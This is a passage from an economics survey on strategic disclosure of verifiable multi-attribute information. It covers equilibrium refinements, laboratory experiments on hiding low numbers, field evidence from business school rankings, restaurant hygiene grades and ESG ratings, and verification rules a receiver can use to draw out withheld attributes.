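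No other equilibrium defeats score disclosure. If a group of types sends some other message in another equilibrium, the type with the highest average score in that group would do at least as well under score disclosure, and strictly better if the group's average scores differ. Celik and Drugov also argue that a simple average is more robust than other scoring rules. Disclosing it is an equilibrium for any distribution of tastes that satisfies their symmetry conditions. A more complicated score may stop being an equilibrium if tastes or buyers' beliefs about quality change.

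The rule assumes that the sender and receiver both know about the other equilibrium and would think of it when they encountered an unexpected message. A familiar format, such as an average rating, makes this more plausible.

### When types can deviate together

*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* proposes a test that does not require a complete alternative equilibrium. A group of types may announce that its members will send certain messages, provided that no type outside the group that would gain from the group's new payoff can send them. The group blocks the original equilibrium if every member gains when the receiver believes the announcement.

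Only one type of sender exists in any particular case, so the test assumes that a sender of type A can work out that type B would make the same claim, and that the receiver can work this out too. To do this, both must know how common the types are and what the sender expects the weights to be.

In the four-type example, A and B can both prove that one of their scores is 4 and the other is 0. Neither C nor D can make this claim. A receiver who interprets it correctly expects (2,2) and pays 2, so A and B each earn 1.41. They earn 1 under full disclosure and 1.29 in the silent pool with C, so the claim overturns both equilibria. It also overturns the equilibria in which C pools with just one of them.

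Two of the six equilibria identified earlier survive. In one, A and B pool while C and D prove their types. In the other, D joins A and B in claiming only that its scores add up to 4. Both give the same payoffs, and the undefeated rule selects the same two.

| Outcome | A and B, each | C | D | Average over types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.104 |
| A, B and C silent | 1.291 | 1.291 | 1.414 | 1.322 |
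| A and B pool, C and D disclose | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.311 |
| Commitment to silence by all four | 1.323 | 1.323 | 1.323 | 1.323 |

A sender that didn't yet know its type would prefer the silent pool of A, B and C to the outcome that passes the test. But once A and B know their types, they gain by separating from C. If the sender could commit to a policy before learning its type, the best choice would be silence by all four types, but this would earn only about 0.001 more than the best equilibrium.

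In another example from *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, applying the test lowers the sender's payoff much more. Products have high or low quality and one of two equally common variants, and the sender's payoff falls if the receiver learns anything about the variant. If everyone is silent, each type earns 0.71. But high-quality sellers can announce their quality without revealing the variant. They then earn 1 and the others earn 0. The average falls to 0.5, which is still much better than the average of -1.5 under full disclosure. As in the score model, sellers reveal what every receiver wants and hide the rest.

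One can find the surviving equilibria by finding the group of types that can secure the highest payoff, removing it, and repeating the process with the remaining types. Each group's payoff must be no higher than the previous group's, and high enough that no remaining type could guarantee itself more. In the earlier example with nine products, this procedure groups the products by average score and removes the groups from highest to lowest, so score disclosure passes the test.

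Sometimes no equilibrium survives the procedure. Suppose type 1 can send message *a* or *b*, type 2 can send only *a*, and type 3 can send only *b*. If types 1 and 2 pool on *a*, they earn 0.5, but type 3 earns 0.9 alone on *b*, so type 1 wants to switch to *b*. If types 1 and 3 pool on *b*, they earn 0.4 and type 2 earns nothing, so types 1 and 2 can gain by pooling on *a*. This cannot happen in the four-type example, because senders there can combine any two claims with "or", and a mixture of beliefs always gives the sender at least as much as the worst belief in it.

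### A receiver with only a few actions

*Withholding Verifiable Information* examines how much a sender can gain when quality has a single dimension but the receiver has few choices. In one example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer buys nothing if she expects quality below 0.5, the basic product if she expects quality from 0.5 up to 0.75, and the product with an add-on if she expects 0.75 or more. The seller earns *p* from the basic product and 1 from the product with the add-on. The partitions that the paper derives imply the following average profits.

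| Profit from the product alone, *p* | Full disclosure | Best equilibrium | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.609 | 0.613 |

At *p* = 0.5, the best policy pools sellers with qualities between about 0.25 and 0.31 with those above 0.69. The pool's average quality is exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle. Sellers with qualities between 0.31 and 0.69 sell only the basic product, even though they are better than some sellers of the bundle. They can't join the pool because they can't truthfully make the claim its members make.

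At *p* = 0.6, the best policy under commitment would have sellers with qualities up to 0.83 sell only the basic product. Those with qualities above 0.75 would rather prove their quality and sell the bundle, so this policy is not an equilibrium. In the best equilibrium, all sellers who sell only the basic product have qualities below 0.75, and average profit is only slightly lower than under commitment. Any average profit between the full-disclosure level and the best-equilibrium level is also possible in some equilibrium.

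*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) allows any number of attributes and assumes that the sender cares only about which of a finite number of actions the receiver takes. Any plan that assigns a definite action to each type is an equilibrium outcome if each type does at least as well as it would by proving itself and the receiver is willing to take the assigned actions. If types vary continuously and the receiver can only say yes or no, the sender can always get its commitment payoff. The sender's best policy wins approval for every type that could win it through proof, and for as many other types as possible while keeping the receiver willing to approve.

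Their receiver has no private weights. If a sender might face either of two kinds of receiver, each of whom can say yes or no, there are four combinations of answers. One can treat these as four actions, but the result for two actions no longer applies. The sender may still gain nothing from commitment, as in the example with types (1,0) and (0,1) and a threshold of 0.4, where the sender is certain to win approval by staying silent.

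Selection rules narrow down the equilibria less when quality has only one dimension. *Withholding Verifiable Information* finds that all the equilibria it constructs from partitions satisfy standard refinements, including one that lets a group of types deviate together by sending a single new message. To win a better action, a group of low types would have to include types that can already get that action by proving their quality. Those types gain nothing by joining, so the group can't form and full disclosure survives. But with two-dimensional types (1,0) and (0,1) and a threshold of 0.4, both types raise their chance of approval from 0.6 to 1 by pooling, so the group-deviation refinement rules out full disclosure.

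### The case for expecting full disclosure

A sender may slightly prefer to tell the truth. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) studies a sender who decides which evidence to show a receiver, who then chooses the sender's reward. Under its truth-leaning rule, the sender reveals everything if this is among its best options, and the receiver takes an unexpected piece of evidence to be all the evidence the sender has. The outcome is the same as if the receiver could commit to a reward policy in advance. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) motivates the rule with a tiny reward for telling the whole truth and a tiny chance that the receiver will see all the evidence anyway, and adds that the equilibrium is the best one for the receiver.

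Truth-leaning requires no coordination between types, and it can determine the outcome when many senders are indifferent. In the earlier example with buyers who value a good at 2 or 3 with equal probability, the monopolist charges 2 if the buyer is silent, so a buyer who values the good at 2 gets no surplus whether she discloses or not. With a tiny reward for the truth, she discloses. The monopolist can then infer that silent buyers value the good at 3, and silence unravels. When values vary continuously, Ali and colleagues find that truth-leaning ensures that every worthwhile sale takes place. It still allows almost any division of the gains that gives the monopolist at least what he would earn from the best single price without disclosure.

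In the four-type example, a tiny reward for proof rules out only the equilibrium in which D pools with A and B, because D earns 1.41 whether or not it pools. Types that strictly gain by pooling still pool despite the reward, so full disclosure and four equilibria with some pooling remain. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* shows that every truth-leaning equilibrium in Hart and colleagues' games passes its test. That result requires the payoff from a mixture of beliefs to lie between the payoffs from the beliefs it combines. The example violates this condition because A and B each earn 1 from proof but 1.41 by pooling.

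Truth-leaning also has problems. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (2020) shows that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the receiver has finitely many actions. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026), where agents form beliefs about what their predecessors hid, truth-leaning conflicts with two other refinements for some parameter values.

The other argument for full disclosure is that receivers may assume the worst about a sender who stays silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* notes that if full disclosure is an equilibrium at all, the most pessimistic interpretation of silence sustains it, even when proof is costly. Its model therefore allows more disclosure than the standard models of costly disclosure predict. The paper also uses a refinement based on credible announcements to identify when partial disclosure is plausible.

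With several attributes, it may be unclear which possibility is the worst. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* gives the example of an incumbent who knows which of two challengers would suit the times and keeps office only if voters can't tell. A voter gets 1 from the right challenger, 0 from the wrong one and 0.9 from the incumbent. The incumbent will reveal the truth only if a voter who hears nothing would believe that one particular challenger is at least 90 percent likely to be the right one, even though the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is right.

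In the four-type example, receivers must be even more confident if both kinds must suspect the same type. Suppose they expect full disclosure, and a sender proves only that it is A or B. If they are 99 percent sure that the sender is A, the claim earns 1.09, more than the 1 that either type gets from exact proof. Receivers deter the claim only if they are certain which of the two types made it.

Full disclosure is much more robust if, under the looser equilibrium concept, each receiver can suspect the type he would like least. If each is 75 percent sure he faces that type, he pays 1, so the vague claim earns no more than exact proof. If receivers are more suspicious, the claim is strictly unprofitable, but the sender has to expect that much suspicion.

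## What experiments and market data show

Researchers have offered several explanations for silence, and each predicts that different senders will stay silent. If receivers are naive and think too little about why a sender said nothing, senders with bad news will hide it. If senders don't know how much weight the receiver gives each dimension, silence appeals most to those who are strong on some dimensions and weak on others. If the best senders are confident that receivers will learn of their quality another way, they may stay silent while slightly worse ones disclose.

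### One secret number

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the classic unraveling argument on 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, and the sender either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high guesses, whatever the true number. Receivers could guess in half steps, which made full disclosure the only sequential equilibrium.

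In sessions where players kept one role throughout and got no feedback, senders revealed 97 percent of 5s, 42 percent of 2s and 11 percent of 1s. The hidden numbers averaged 1.73, but receivers guessed 2.24 on average, so senders with a 2 did better by hiding it. Senders judged these guesses accurately. When Jin and colleagues later asked them to estimate the average guess after silence, they put it at 2.27. Receivers were less accurate about senders. They thought senders had revealed only 27 percent of 2s, which made silent senders seem more likely to hold a 2 than they were.

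Receivers' mistakes were just as large when the stakes were ten times higher. Showing players how often others had revealed each number did not help, and neither did having them switch roles. But guesses improved a lot when players both switched roles and learned the true number after every round. In the last 15 rounds of those sessions, receivers' average guess was 1.50, close to the hidden numbers' average of 1.46.

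### Two secret numbers

Farina and Leccese (2025) added a second attribute in *Hiding a Flaw?*. Of their 120 University of Maryland undergraduates, half played with one secret number and half with two. Everyone played 50 rounds in a fixed role without feedback. In the two-number game, the sender could reveal both numbers, either one, or neither, and the receiver guessed both. The computer then picked one of the two numbers at random and paid both players according to the guess for that number.

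Farina and Leccese expected that receivers who saw one number next to a blank would become suspicious of the blank, and that senders would anticipate this and disclose more.

| | One number, Jin and colleagues | One number, Farina and Leccese | Two numbers, Farina and Leccese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s revealed | 11% | 6% | 16% |
| 2s revealed | 42% | 29% | 51% |
| 3s revealed | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| 4s revealed | 94% | 92% | 91% |
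| 5s revealed | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| All numbers revealed | 66% | 57% | 65% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Average guess for a hidden number | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.58 |

With two numbers instead of one, senders revealed 33.4 percent of 1s and 2s, up from 16.5 percent, and 65.0 percent of all numbers, up from 57.2 percent. Most of the increase came from 2s, and disclosure of higher numbers did not change significantly. But senders revealed everything less often, in 47 percent of rounds with two numbers compared with 57 percent of rounds with one. In another 37 percent of two-number rounds, they revealed only one number, usually the higher one.

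The second number may have caused less of the increase than it appears to. In the sessions that Jin and colleagues ran with fixed roles and no feedback, senders with only one number revealed 66 percent of all numbers and 27 percent of 1s and 2s. The first figure matches the two-number game, and the second is more than halfway from the Maryland one-number rate to the two-number rate. The two laboratories used slightly different rules, and only the Maryland sessions compare one number with two directly. But each Maryland game had only 30 senders, and an unusually secretive group in the one-number game would have produced a similar gap.

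Receivers did not become more suspicious. Farina and Leccese describe the guesses after silence as close to 3, the average of all the numbers, but the average guesses they report are lower, at 2.25 with one number and 2.58 with two. Receivers were therefore somewhat skeptical, but they still overestimated hidden numbers by about 0.5 in the one-number game and 0.7 in the two-number game.

### What senders expected

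In the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese also paid players for accurate statements of their beliefs. Senders said how likely each guess was after a given message, and receivers said how likely each hidden number was.

| | One number, hidden | Two numbers, both hidden | Two numbers, one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess that senders expected | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| Hidden number that receivers expected | 1.99 | 2.36 | 2.44 |

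Senders expected more skepticism only when they revealed one number and hid the other. That expectation might be enough to explain why they revealed more 2s. A sender who expects a guess of 1.98 gains almost nothing by hiding a 2, so a small drop in the expected guess could change the decision. But receivers were no more pessimistic about a blank next to a revealed number than about two blanks. They thought it fairly likely that the hidden number was higher than the revealed one. By revealing so many low numbers, senders earned less than they could have.

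The measured beliefs account for only part of the increase. Senders with two numbers were about 8 percentage points more likely to reveal a number. The difference was still about 6 points in Farina and Leccese's regression, which controls for whether each number was above the guess its sender expected after silence.

Naive receivers can't fully explain silence. Farina and Leccese cite an experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which disclosure was incomplete even though a computer played the receiver and so could not be naive.

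### Six pairs that could stay silent

The two-number game has a second equilibrium, in which some senders would stay silent even if receivers were fully rational. Senders with (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), (1,3) or (3,1) reveal nothing, and all others reveal both numbers. The receiver guesses (2,2) if both numbers are hidden, and guesses 1 for the hidden number if only one is hidden.

The sender's payoff is concave in the guess: about −29 for a guess of 1, and 17, 57, 90 and 110 for guesses of 2, 3, 4 and 5. A sender with (1,3) averages 14.0 by revealing both numbers and gets 16.9 by staying silent. A sender with (2,2) gets 16.9 either way. A sender with (1,4) averages about 30 by disclosing, so it does not stay silent.

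This equilibrium depends on receivers having to guess whole numbers. On each attribute, three of the six silent pairs have a 1, two have a 2 and one has a 3, so the average is 1.67 and the best whole-number guess is 2. If receivers could guess any fraction, their best guess would be about 1.63, and a silent sender would earn only about 0.2. Senders with (1,3) and (2,2) would then disclose, and the rest of the pool would unravel. Allowing half steps, as Jin and colleagues did, would be enough to break the equilibrium, because the best guess would then be 1.5.

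Players did not follow this equilibrium closely. Senders with one of the six pairs revealed nothing 48 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for all other pairs. The equilibrium's most distinctive prediction is that senders with a 1 and a 3 hide both numbers, but they did so only 25 percent of the time. More often they showed the 3 and hid the 1. When a sender hid only one number, receivers guessed that it was about 2.6, while the equilibrium guess is 1.

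### What the experiment leaves untested

The computer bases payment on one of the two numbers, chosen at random, so the sender's payoff has the same form as in the earlier four-type example, where each receiver cared about only one attribute. But the experiment does not test the effect of unknown weights, because all players know that the two numbers are equally likely to count, and no senders learn in advance which one will. A direct test would compare senders who know what the receiver cares about with senders who don't.

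Senders also could not reveal only their total, which is how lopsided types pool in Celik and Drugov's model. A sender with (1,5) earns 40 on average by revealing both numbers. If it could instead prove only that they add up to 6, the receiver's best guess would be 3 for each, and the sender would earn 57.

What senders did with a total of 6 looks more like a response to naive receivers than like insurance against unknown weights.

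| Numbers held | Revealed neither | Revealed one | Revealed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 5% | 81% | 15% |
| 2 and 4 | 2% | 52% | 46% |
| 3 and 3 | 10% | 22% | 68% |

As the theory of unknown weights predicts, lopsided senders revealed both numbers less often than balanced ones. But 77 percent of senders with a 1 and a 5 showed only the 5, which reveals their strong attribute and so provides no insurance against unknown weights. Showing only the 5 earns more if receivers are not very skeptical. If they are equally likely to guess 2 or 3 for a blank, it earns an average of about 73, compared with 40 for showing both numbers and 37 for showing neither.

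### Business schools that don't mention their rank

In most markets that economists have studied, the worse firms stay silent, but business schools are an exception. For *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) checked the main web pages of 240 American business schools in the spring of 2012 and found at least one ranking on 65 percent of them. They also recorded whether schools mentioned two distinctions that do not rank schools: inclusion in the Princeton Review's list of about 300 top schools, and accreditation by the AACSB, which accredits about 5 percent of business schools worldwide but nearly all of those in the sample.

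| Rank in *U.S. News & World Report* | Show any ranking | Mention the Princeton Review list | Mention accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 11–25 | 40% | 0% | 7% |
| 26–50 | 88% | 0% | 21% |
| 51–75 | 76% | 7% | 35% |
| 76–116 | 67% | 9% | 64% |
| Unranked | 66% | 30% | 78% |

Bond and Zeng cite this pattern in support of their prediction that types at both extremes stay silent. Luca and Smith prefer to explain it by countersignaling. In a 2002 model of countersignaling by Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, the best types stay silent because they expect other information to favor them.

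Suppose schools are worth 3, 2 or 1 to applicants, and only the two better kinds can show a good ranking. Applicants also ask a former student, who always praises the best schools, praises the middling ones 40 percent of the time, and never praises the worst. In one equilibrium, only the middling schools show their ranking. Applicants value a silent school at 3 if they hear praise and at 1 if they don't. The best schools get 3 by staying silent and would get only 2 by showing a ranking, since applicants would take them for middling ones. A middling school gets 2 by showing its ranking and would average only 1.8 by staying silent, with a 40 percent chance of 3 and a 60 percent chance of 1.

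The extremes are silent here, as in Bond and Zeng's model, but in that model the audience can't tell one extreme from the other. In countersignaling, the best types can stay silent because the audience won't mistake them for the worst. Applicants to Stanford don't confuse it with an unranked school, and few people want a school that is worse on every ranking. Top schools' confidence that applicants will recognize their quality therefore explains their silence better than applicants' unknown weights do. The press data also fit this explanation. Among business schools of similar rank, having twice as many mentions in the *New York Times* is associated with a disclosure rate about 3 percentage points lower.

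A simpler possibility is that applicants already know how good the top schools are, so these schools have little reason to post their rankings. Luca and Smith reply that posting a ranking costs almost nothing and that rankings influence applications even to the best schools. Still, the top group has only about eleven schools, and some may have shown their rankings on admissions pages, which Luca and Smith did not search.

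Naive readers may help explain what the other schools chose to show. The five main overall rankings put 15 different programs in their top tens, so many schools could find a flattering result somewhere. Of the schools that mentioned rankings, 72 percent left out details. If the school in 20th place calls itself "top 20", a skeptical reader will correctly assume that it is 20th, as with Grossman's boxes of apples. But 12 percent of all the schools said only that they were highly ranked, without naming the ranking or their place in it. A skeptical reader would learn little from that, so these schools presumably expect some readers to be less skeptical.

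### Restaurants that decline an A

In October 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began letting restaurants choose whether to receive hygiene grades. The inspector arrives unannounced and, before starting the inspection, asks whether the restaurant wants a letter grade from A to D posted on the county's website. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, studied about 65,000 routine inspections under this system through March 2013. Restaurants agreed to a grade in 58 percent of them.

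Bederson and colleagues used inspection results to work out what grades restaurants would have received if they had not declined to be graded. Overall, disclosure rose with quality, with 66 percent of A restaurants agreeing to a grade, compared with 49 percent of Bs and 30 percent of Cs and Ds. But disclosure was slightly lower among restaurants with no violations in their latest inspection, 60 percent of which agreed, than among those that earned an A despite one to three minor violations, 67 percent of which agreed.

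Unknown weights are a poor explanation for this, because hardly anyone prefers a dirtier kitchen. Restaurants also risk a bad grade, since they must decide whether to agree to one before they know what it will be. But among A restaurants, those that agreed had more variable records than those that declined, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of a bad grade drove the decision.

Bederson and colleagues conclude that countersignaling best explains why disclosure drops among the best restaurants. Among A-grade restaurants, those with better Yelp reviews and past inspections were less likely to disclose their grades, but this pattern did not hold at lower grades. *False Modesty*, a later paper on the same puzzle, suggests a related reason not to disclose, since diners may take boasting about good news as a bad sign.

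Confidence explains only a small share of the missing grades, though. The dip is 7 percentage points, while a third of the A restaurants with minor violations also declined a grade. Most of these cases may have more ordinary causes. A restaurant that did nothing got no grade, and the manager may have been away when the inspector called or may not have wanted to decide. Declining a grade also hid very little, because the county published every restaurant's violations and the grading rules, so a determined diner could work out the grade.

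In one neighborhood, a research assistant found that 7 of 26 restaurants had posted their grade cards on the premises, and all seven had an A. Naive or inattentive diners would make it easier for restaurants with poor results to withhold them, but the study does not measure what diners inferred.

### How much raters disagree about weights

The business school and restaurant studies concern qualities that nearly everyone wants. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance are closer to the theory, because they combine many attributes with no agreed way to weigh them. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global. An earlier version covered five agencies, whose ratings had an average correlation of 0.61, according to MIT Sloan.

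Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' methods into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement, where agencies score the same category differently, account for 56 percent. Differences in scope, where one agency includes a category that another leaves out, account for 38 percent. Differences in the weights that agencies give to shared categories account for the remaining 6 percent.

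The 6 percent figure understates how much weights matter in the sense used here, because an agency that leaves out a category gives it a weight of zero. If one agency rates only emissions and another gives equal weight to emissions and labor practices, their weights are (1,0) and (½,½), but the study counts this as a difference in scope. Scope and weight together make up 44 percent of the disagreement. A company that doesn't know which agency an investor relies on may therefore be quite unsure how the investor will weigh its attributes.

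The larger part, measurement, is a problem for the theory because the models assume that all receivers read a proven score the same way. When agencies score the same category differently, a company can't be sure what its evidence will prove. A cautious company might therefore prefer silence even if all investors used the same weights. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company influences the scores it gives in particular categories, so good news about one attribute may raise the scores of others.

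The study examines how agencies rate companies, not what companies choose to disclose. It therefore can't show whether companies respond by staying silent, or whether unknown weights, naive readers or confidence best explains their silence. Investors may also weigh the categories differently from the agencies whose ratings they buy.

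## What a receiver can do to draw out withheld attributes

An investor who wants companies to report on every category can start by telling them how he weighs the categories. If uncertainty about his weights makes silence attractive, removing that uncertainty should lead companies to disclose some of what they withhold.

### Publishing the weights

In the four-type example, publishing the weights works, because unraveling then resumes and the receiver learns what each product is worth to him.

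A receiver who publishes his weights may learn only the weighted total of the attributes. Celik and Drugov consider a seller who knows the buyer's weights, and find one equilibrium in which it proves both attributes and another in which it proves only their weighted total. If the published weights are ½ and ½, the sellers of (4,0), (0,4) and (2,2) can all prove a total of 2 and disclose nothing more. That is enough for a receiver with those weights, but not for a reader with different ones, or for the same receiver if his weights later change.

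Publishing weights can also cost a buyer money. In the same benchmark, a seller who knows the buyer's weights charges exactly what the product is worth to that buyer, who then gains nothing from the purchase. Publishing weights therefore suits regulators, committees and others who don't face a seller that can tailor its price to them.

Even known weights do not guarantee disclosure when the receiver can only approve or reject. Suppose (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common, the approval threshold is 0.4, and the receiver announces a weight of 0.1 on the first attribute. If both sellers are silent, he expects a value of 0.5 and approves. The seller of (0,1) has no reason to offer proof because it is approved anyway, and the seller of (1,0), whose product is worth only 0.1 to him, is approved too. A tiny reward for proof would lead the seller of (0,1) to disclose, and silence would then reveal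 the seller of (1,0). When the weights were unknown, both sellers strictly gained from silence, so a tiny reward would not have led either to disclose.

### When the sender can show only one attribute

An advertisement or a short interview may leave room for only one attribute, and a sender who knows what the receiver wants can choose the one the receiver will like best. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, ask whether this hurts the receiver. In their model, each of two attributes adds some amount to a product's value for the receiver. The two amounts are independent draws from the same distribution and already reflect his tastes. He accepts the product if he expects it to be worth more than his alternative.

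A sender who knows the receiver's tastes shows the attribute he would like better, while one who doesn't in effect picks at random. If each attribute adds between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, a wary receiver who sees 0.8 from a sender who knows his tastes infers that the other attribute adds at most 0.8 and counts it as 0.4. An unwary receiver counts it as 0.5, the overall average. The model gives these results when the receiver's alternative is worth 1.

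| What the receiver sees | Chance that he accepts | His average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A random attribute | 0.50 | 1.125 |
| The better attribute, if he is wary | 0.56 | 1.148 |
| The better attribute, if he is unwary | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Both attributes | 0.50 | 1.167 |

The wary receiver gains from selection because the attribute he sees sets an upper limit on the one he doesn't. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that he gains for many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential. The result also holds when he weighs the attributes unequally, at least if values are uniformly distributed. His inference requires the sender to show its best attribute, but in a related model, *Selected Facts*, the sender sometimes understates its case.

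If the distribution of values is symmetric with a single peak, selection hurts an unwary receiver whenever his alternative is worth less than the average product. He is already inclined to accept, and a flattering attribute makes him accept too often. But if he chooses between similar senders who all select, he overestimates each in the same way and makes the same choice as a wary receiver.

Even a wary receiver does worse when the sender chooses which attribute to show, if very bad values are common enough. Suppose a product has two attributes, each with a one-in-ten chance of a fault. A sound attribute adds 1 to the product's value, a faulty one adds nothing, and the alternative is worth 1.85. If the receiver sees a random attribute and it is sound, he expects a value of 1.9 and accepts, for an average payoff of about 1.90 across all cases. If the sender chooses the attribute, the sender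 can hide a fault whenever only one attribute is faulty. The expected value after seeing a sound attribute is then only 1.82, so the receiver always takes the alternative and gets 1.85.

Selective disclosure can also hurt buyers when sellers set a personal price for each one. With two sellers, each buyer pays the difference between his values for the two products. Selective disclosure widens that difference, which leaves wary buyers worse off, though they gain if there are enough sellers. A single seller takes all of a wary buyer's gain with or without selective disclosure, and charges an unwary buyer more than the product is worth to him on average.

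### Counting blanks as zeros

A receiver can also announce that he will count each attribute at the lowest value consistent with what the sender has proved. The seller of (4,0) then gets credit for the product's durability only by proving it. The seller gets no credit for claiming only that the scores add up to 4, because either score could still be zero. Unlike the first measure, this one does not require the receiver to reveal his weights.

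However, the receiver will want to break his rule of treating a silent seller's product as worthless. Suppose he is equally likely to care only about durability or only about speed, and his alternative is worth 1.5. The sellers of (4,0) and (0,4) are equally common and want only to be accepted. If both are silent, he expects (2,2), which is worth 2 to him, so he would rather accept. Sellers who foresee this stay silent, because they will always be accepted if they do, but only half the time if they prove their product's attributes.

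If the receiver has bound himself to the rule, silence always fails and both sellers offer proof. He gets 4 when the product suits him and takes the alternative when it doesn't, for an average of 2.75 instead of 2. A binding rule is stronger than skeptical belief, which he can't maintain when sellers really do pool, because a receiver who knows that half of the silent products are durable can't sincerely think that none are. Under a binding rule, sellers know how he will act whatever he believes, so the rule eliminates the silent equilibrium as well as supporting full disclosure.

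A receiver could commit to a fixed scoring rule by giving the scoring to someone with no discretion, or by dealing with so many senders that he would lose his reputation if he made one exception. The rule would also keep receivers from trusting senders too much, since receivers in the experiment by Jin and colleagues overestimated hidden numbers.

The rule penalizes honest senders who have no evidence. If a fifth of sellers can't prove anything, whichever product they have, the receiver rejects them all and his average falls to 2.5, which is still better than the 2 he gets when everyone is silent. The rule stops being worthwhile for him once more than three-fifths of sellers lack evidence.

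Some receivers instead require a minimum score, say 1, on every attribute. Neither (4,0) nor (0,4) meets it, so both sellers fail if they prove their scores. But an official who fills in blanks with market averages will give a product with no disclosed scores a 2 on each attribute and approve it. Both sellers therefore hide their scores, even though they know exactly what the requirement is. The minimum works as intended only if the official has also committed to counting blanks as zeros.

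### Checking one claim

A receiver may have to rely on claims that the sender cannot prove but the receiver can check. An employer, for example, may have time to call only one of an applicant's two former employers. If the only products are (4,0) and (0,4), checking durability alone identifies the product. If (4,4) and (0,0) are also on the market, a durable product may be fast or slow, so the sellers of (4,0) and (0,4) can both claim (4,4) and hope that the receiver checks the attribute on which their product scores 4.

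Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study how a receiver can minimize mistakes when he must accept or reject a product and can check only one attribute. Suppose he wants to accept only (4,4). When a seller claims to have it, the receiver can reject the claim, check durability or check speed. Rejecting is a mistake if the claim is true, checking durability lets (4,0) through, and checking speed lets (0,4) through. However he mixes these responses, his chances of a mistake on the three products add up to at least one. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle.

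A receiver who can check only one of a product's two scores can still reduce his mistakes by letting the sender choose which one. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and he wants to accept products whose scores add up to at least 1. If he always checks the first score and accepts if it is at least ½, he is wrong a quarter of the time. If he asks the sender to point to a score of at least two-thirds and accepts if the check confirms it, he is wrong only a sixth of the time. He wrongly rejects products like (0.6, 0.6) and wrongly accepts products like (0.7, 0.1). Glazer and Rubinstein show that no rule does better, by grouping the products into threes and applying the L-principle to each group.

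In other cases the receiver should choose at random which attribute to check. Suppose a product has three attributes, each equally likely to be good or bad, and he wants at least two good ones. He can ask the sender to name two good attributes, then toss a coin to decide which one to check. He will be wrong only when the product has exactly one good attribute and the coin picks that one, which happens in 3 cases out of 16. Without the coin, he would be wrong in at least 4 out of 16.

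With two attributes and a finite number of types, the receiver can follow at least one optimal rule without committing to it in advance, whereas the rule about blanks requires commitment. Sellers of acceptable products tell the truth, and the others imitate them in proportions that leave the receiver willing to carry out the rule's checks.

### When one check reveals everything

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, consider a receiver who wants to learn every attribute exactly and a sender whose payoff depends on what the receiver believes. In their main example, a firm can test a job candidate in either math or coding, and the candidate wants the firm to think the sum of his two skills is high. If the candidate chooses which skill is tested, the firm learns his better skill and an upper limit on the other.

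The firm can learn a candidate's math and coding skills by testing only one of them. It asks him what share of his total skill is in math, then tests math with that probability and coding otherwise. A candidate with 0.6 in math and 0.2 in coding should answer three-quarters. The firm can then use his answer and the test result to calculate the untested skill, so if it finds 0.6 in math, it infers 0.2 in coding, and vice versa.

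If he says one half instead, a math test makes the firm infer 0.6 for each skill, a total of 1.2, and a coding test makes it infer 0.2 for each, a total of 0.4. The average is 0.8, his true total, so he gains nothing by lying. Overstating his share of math raises the total the firm would infer from a coding test but makes that test less likely, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A candidate who cares only about the average impression he makes is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A risk-averse candidate strictly prefers the truth, because the result depends on which test he gets only if he lies. Carroll and Egorov prove that any check of this kind that induces truth-telling still does so if the sender becomes more risk-averse. Risk aversion therefore encourages honesty here, although it encouraged silence when the receiver's weights were unknown.

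With two attributes, one check can reveal everything exactly when a product that is strong on both is worth no more to the sender than the two one-sided products combined:

*V*(*a*₁,*a*₂) ≤ *V*(*a*₁,0) + *V*(0,*a*₂)

*V* is the sender's payoff when the receiver is sure of the sender's type, with *V*(0,0) = 0. Suppose *V*(4,4) = 2 and *V*(4,0) = *V*(0,4) = 1. If the receiver checks each attribute half the time and treats a sender caught lying as (0,0), a (4,0) sender who claims (4,4) earns 1 on average, the same as by telling the truth. If *V*(4,4) were 3, lying would earn 1.5 on average. Checking speed more often would deter this sender but tempt a (0,4) sender to lie.

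The condition holds for every sender with a concave payoff who doesn't know the weights, because a second strength then adds no more to the sender's payoff than it would alone. The receiver still needs to know *V*, and therefore the weights the sender expects, but doesn't need to know how common each type is.

Approval decisions may not meet the condition for one check to be enough. Suppose products score 0 or 1 on each of two attributes, and the receiver approves a product if its weighted score reaches a threshold. The weights add up to 1, and every way of splitting them is equally likely. At a threshold of 0.4, the one-sided products, (1,0) and (0,1), each win approval with probability 0.6 and (1,1) always wins it, so one check is enough. At a threshold of 0.6, the one-sided products each win with probability 0.4. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so no pattern of single checks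 can deter both sellers. One check also fails if the seller's payoff is its lower score, as it may be when the receiver sets a minimum for each attribute.

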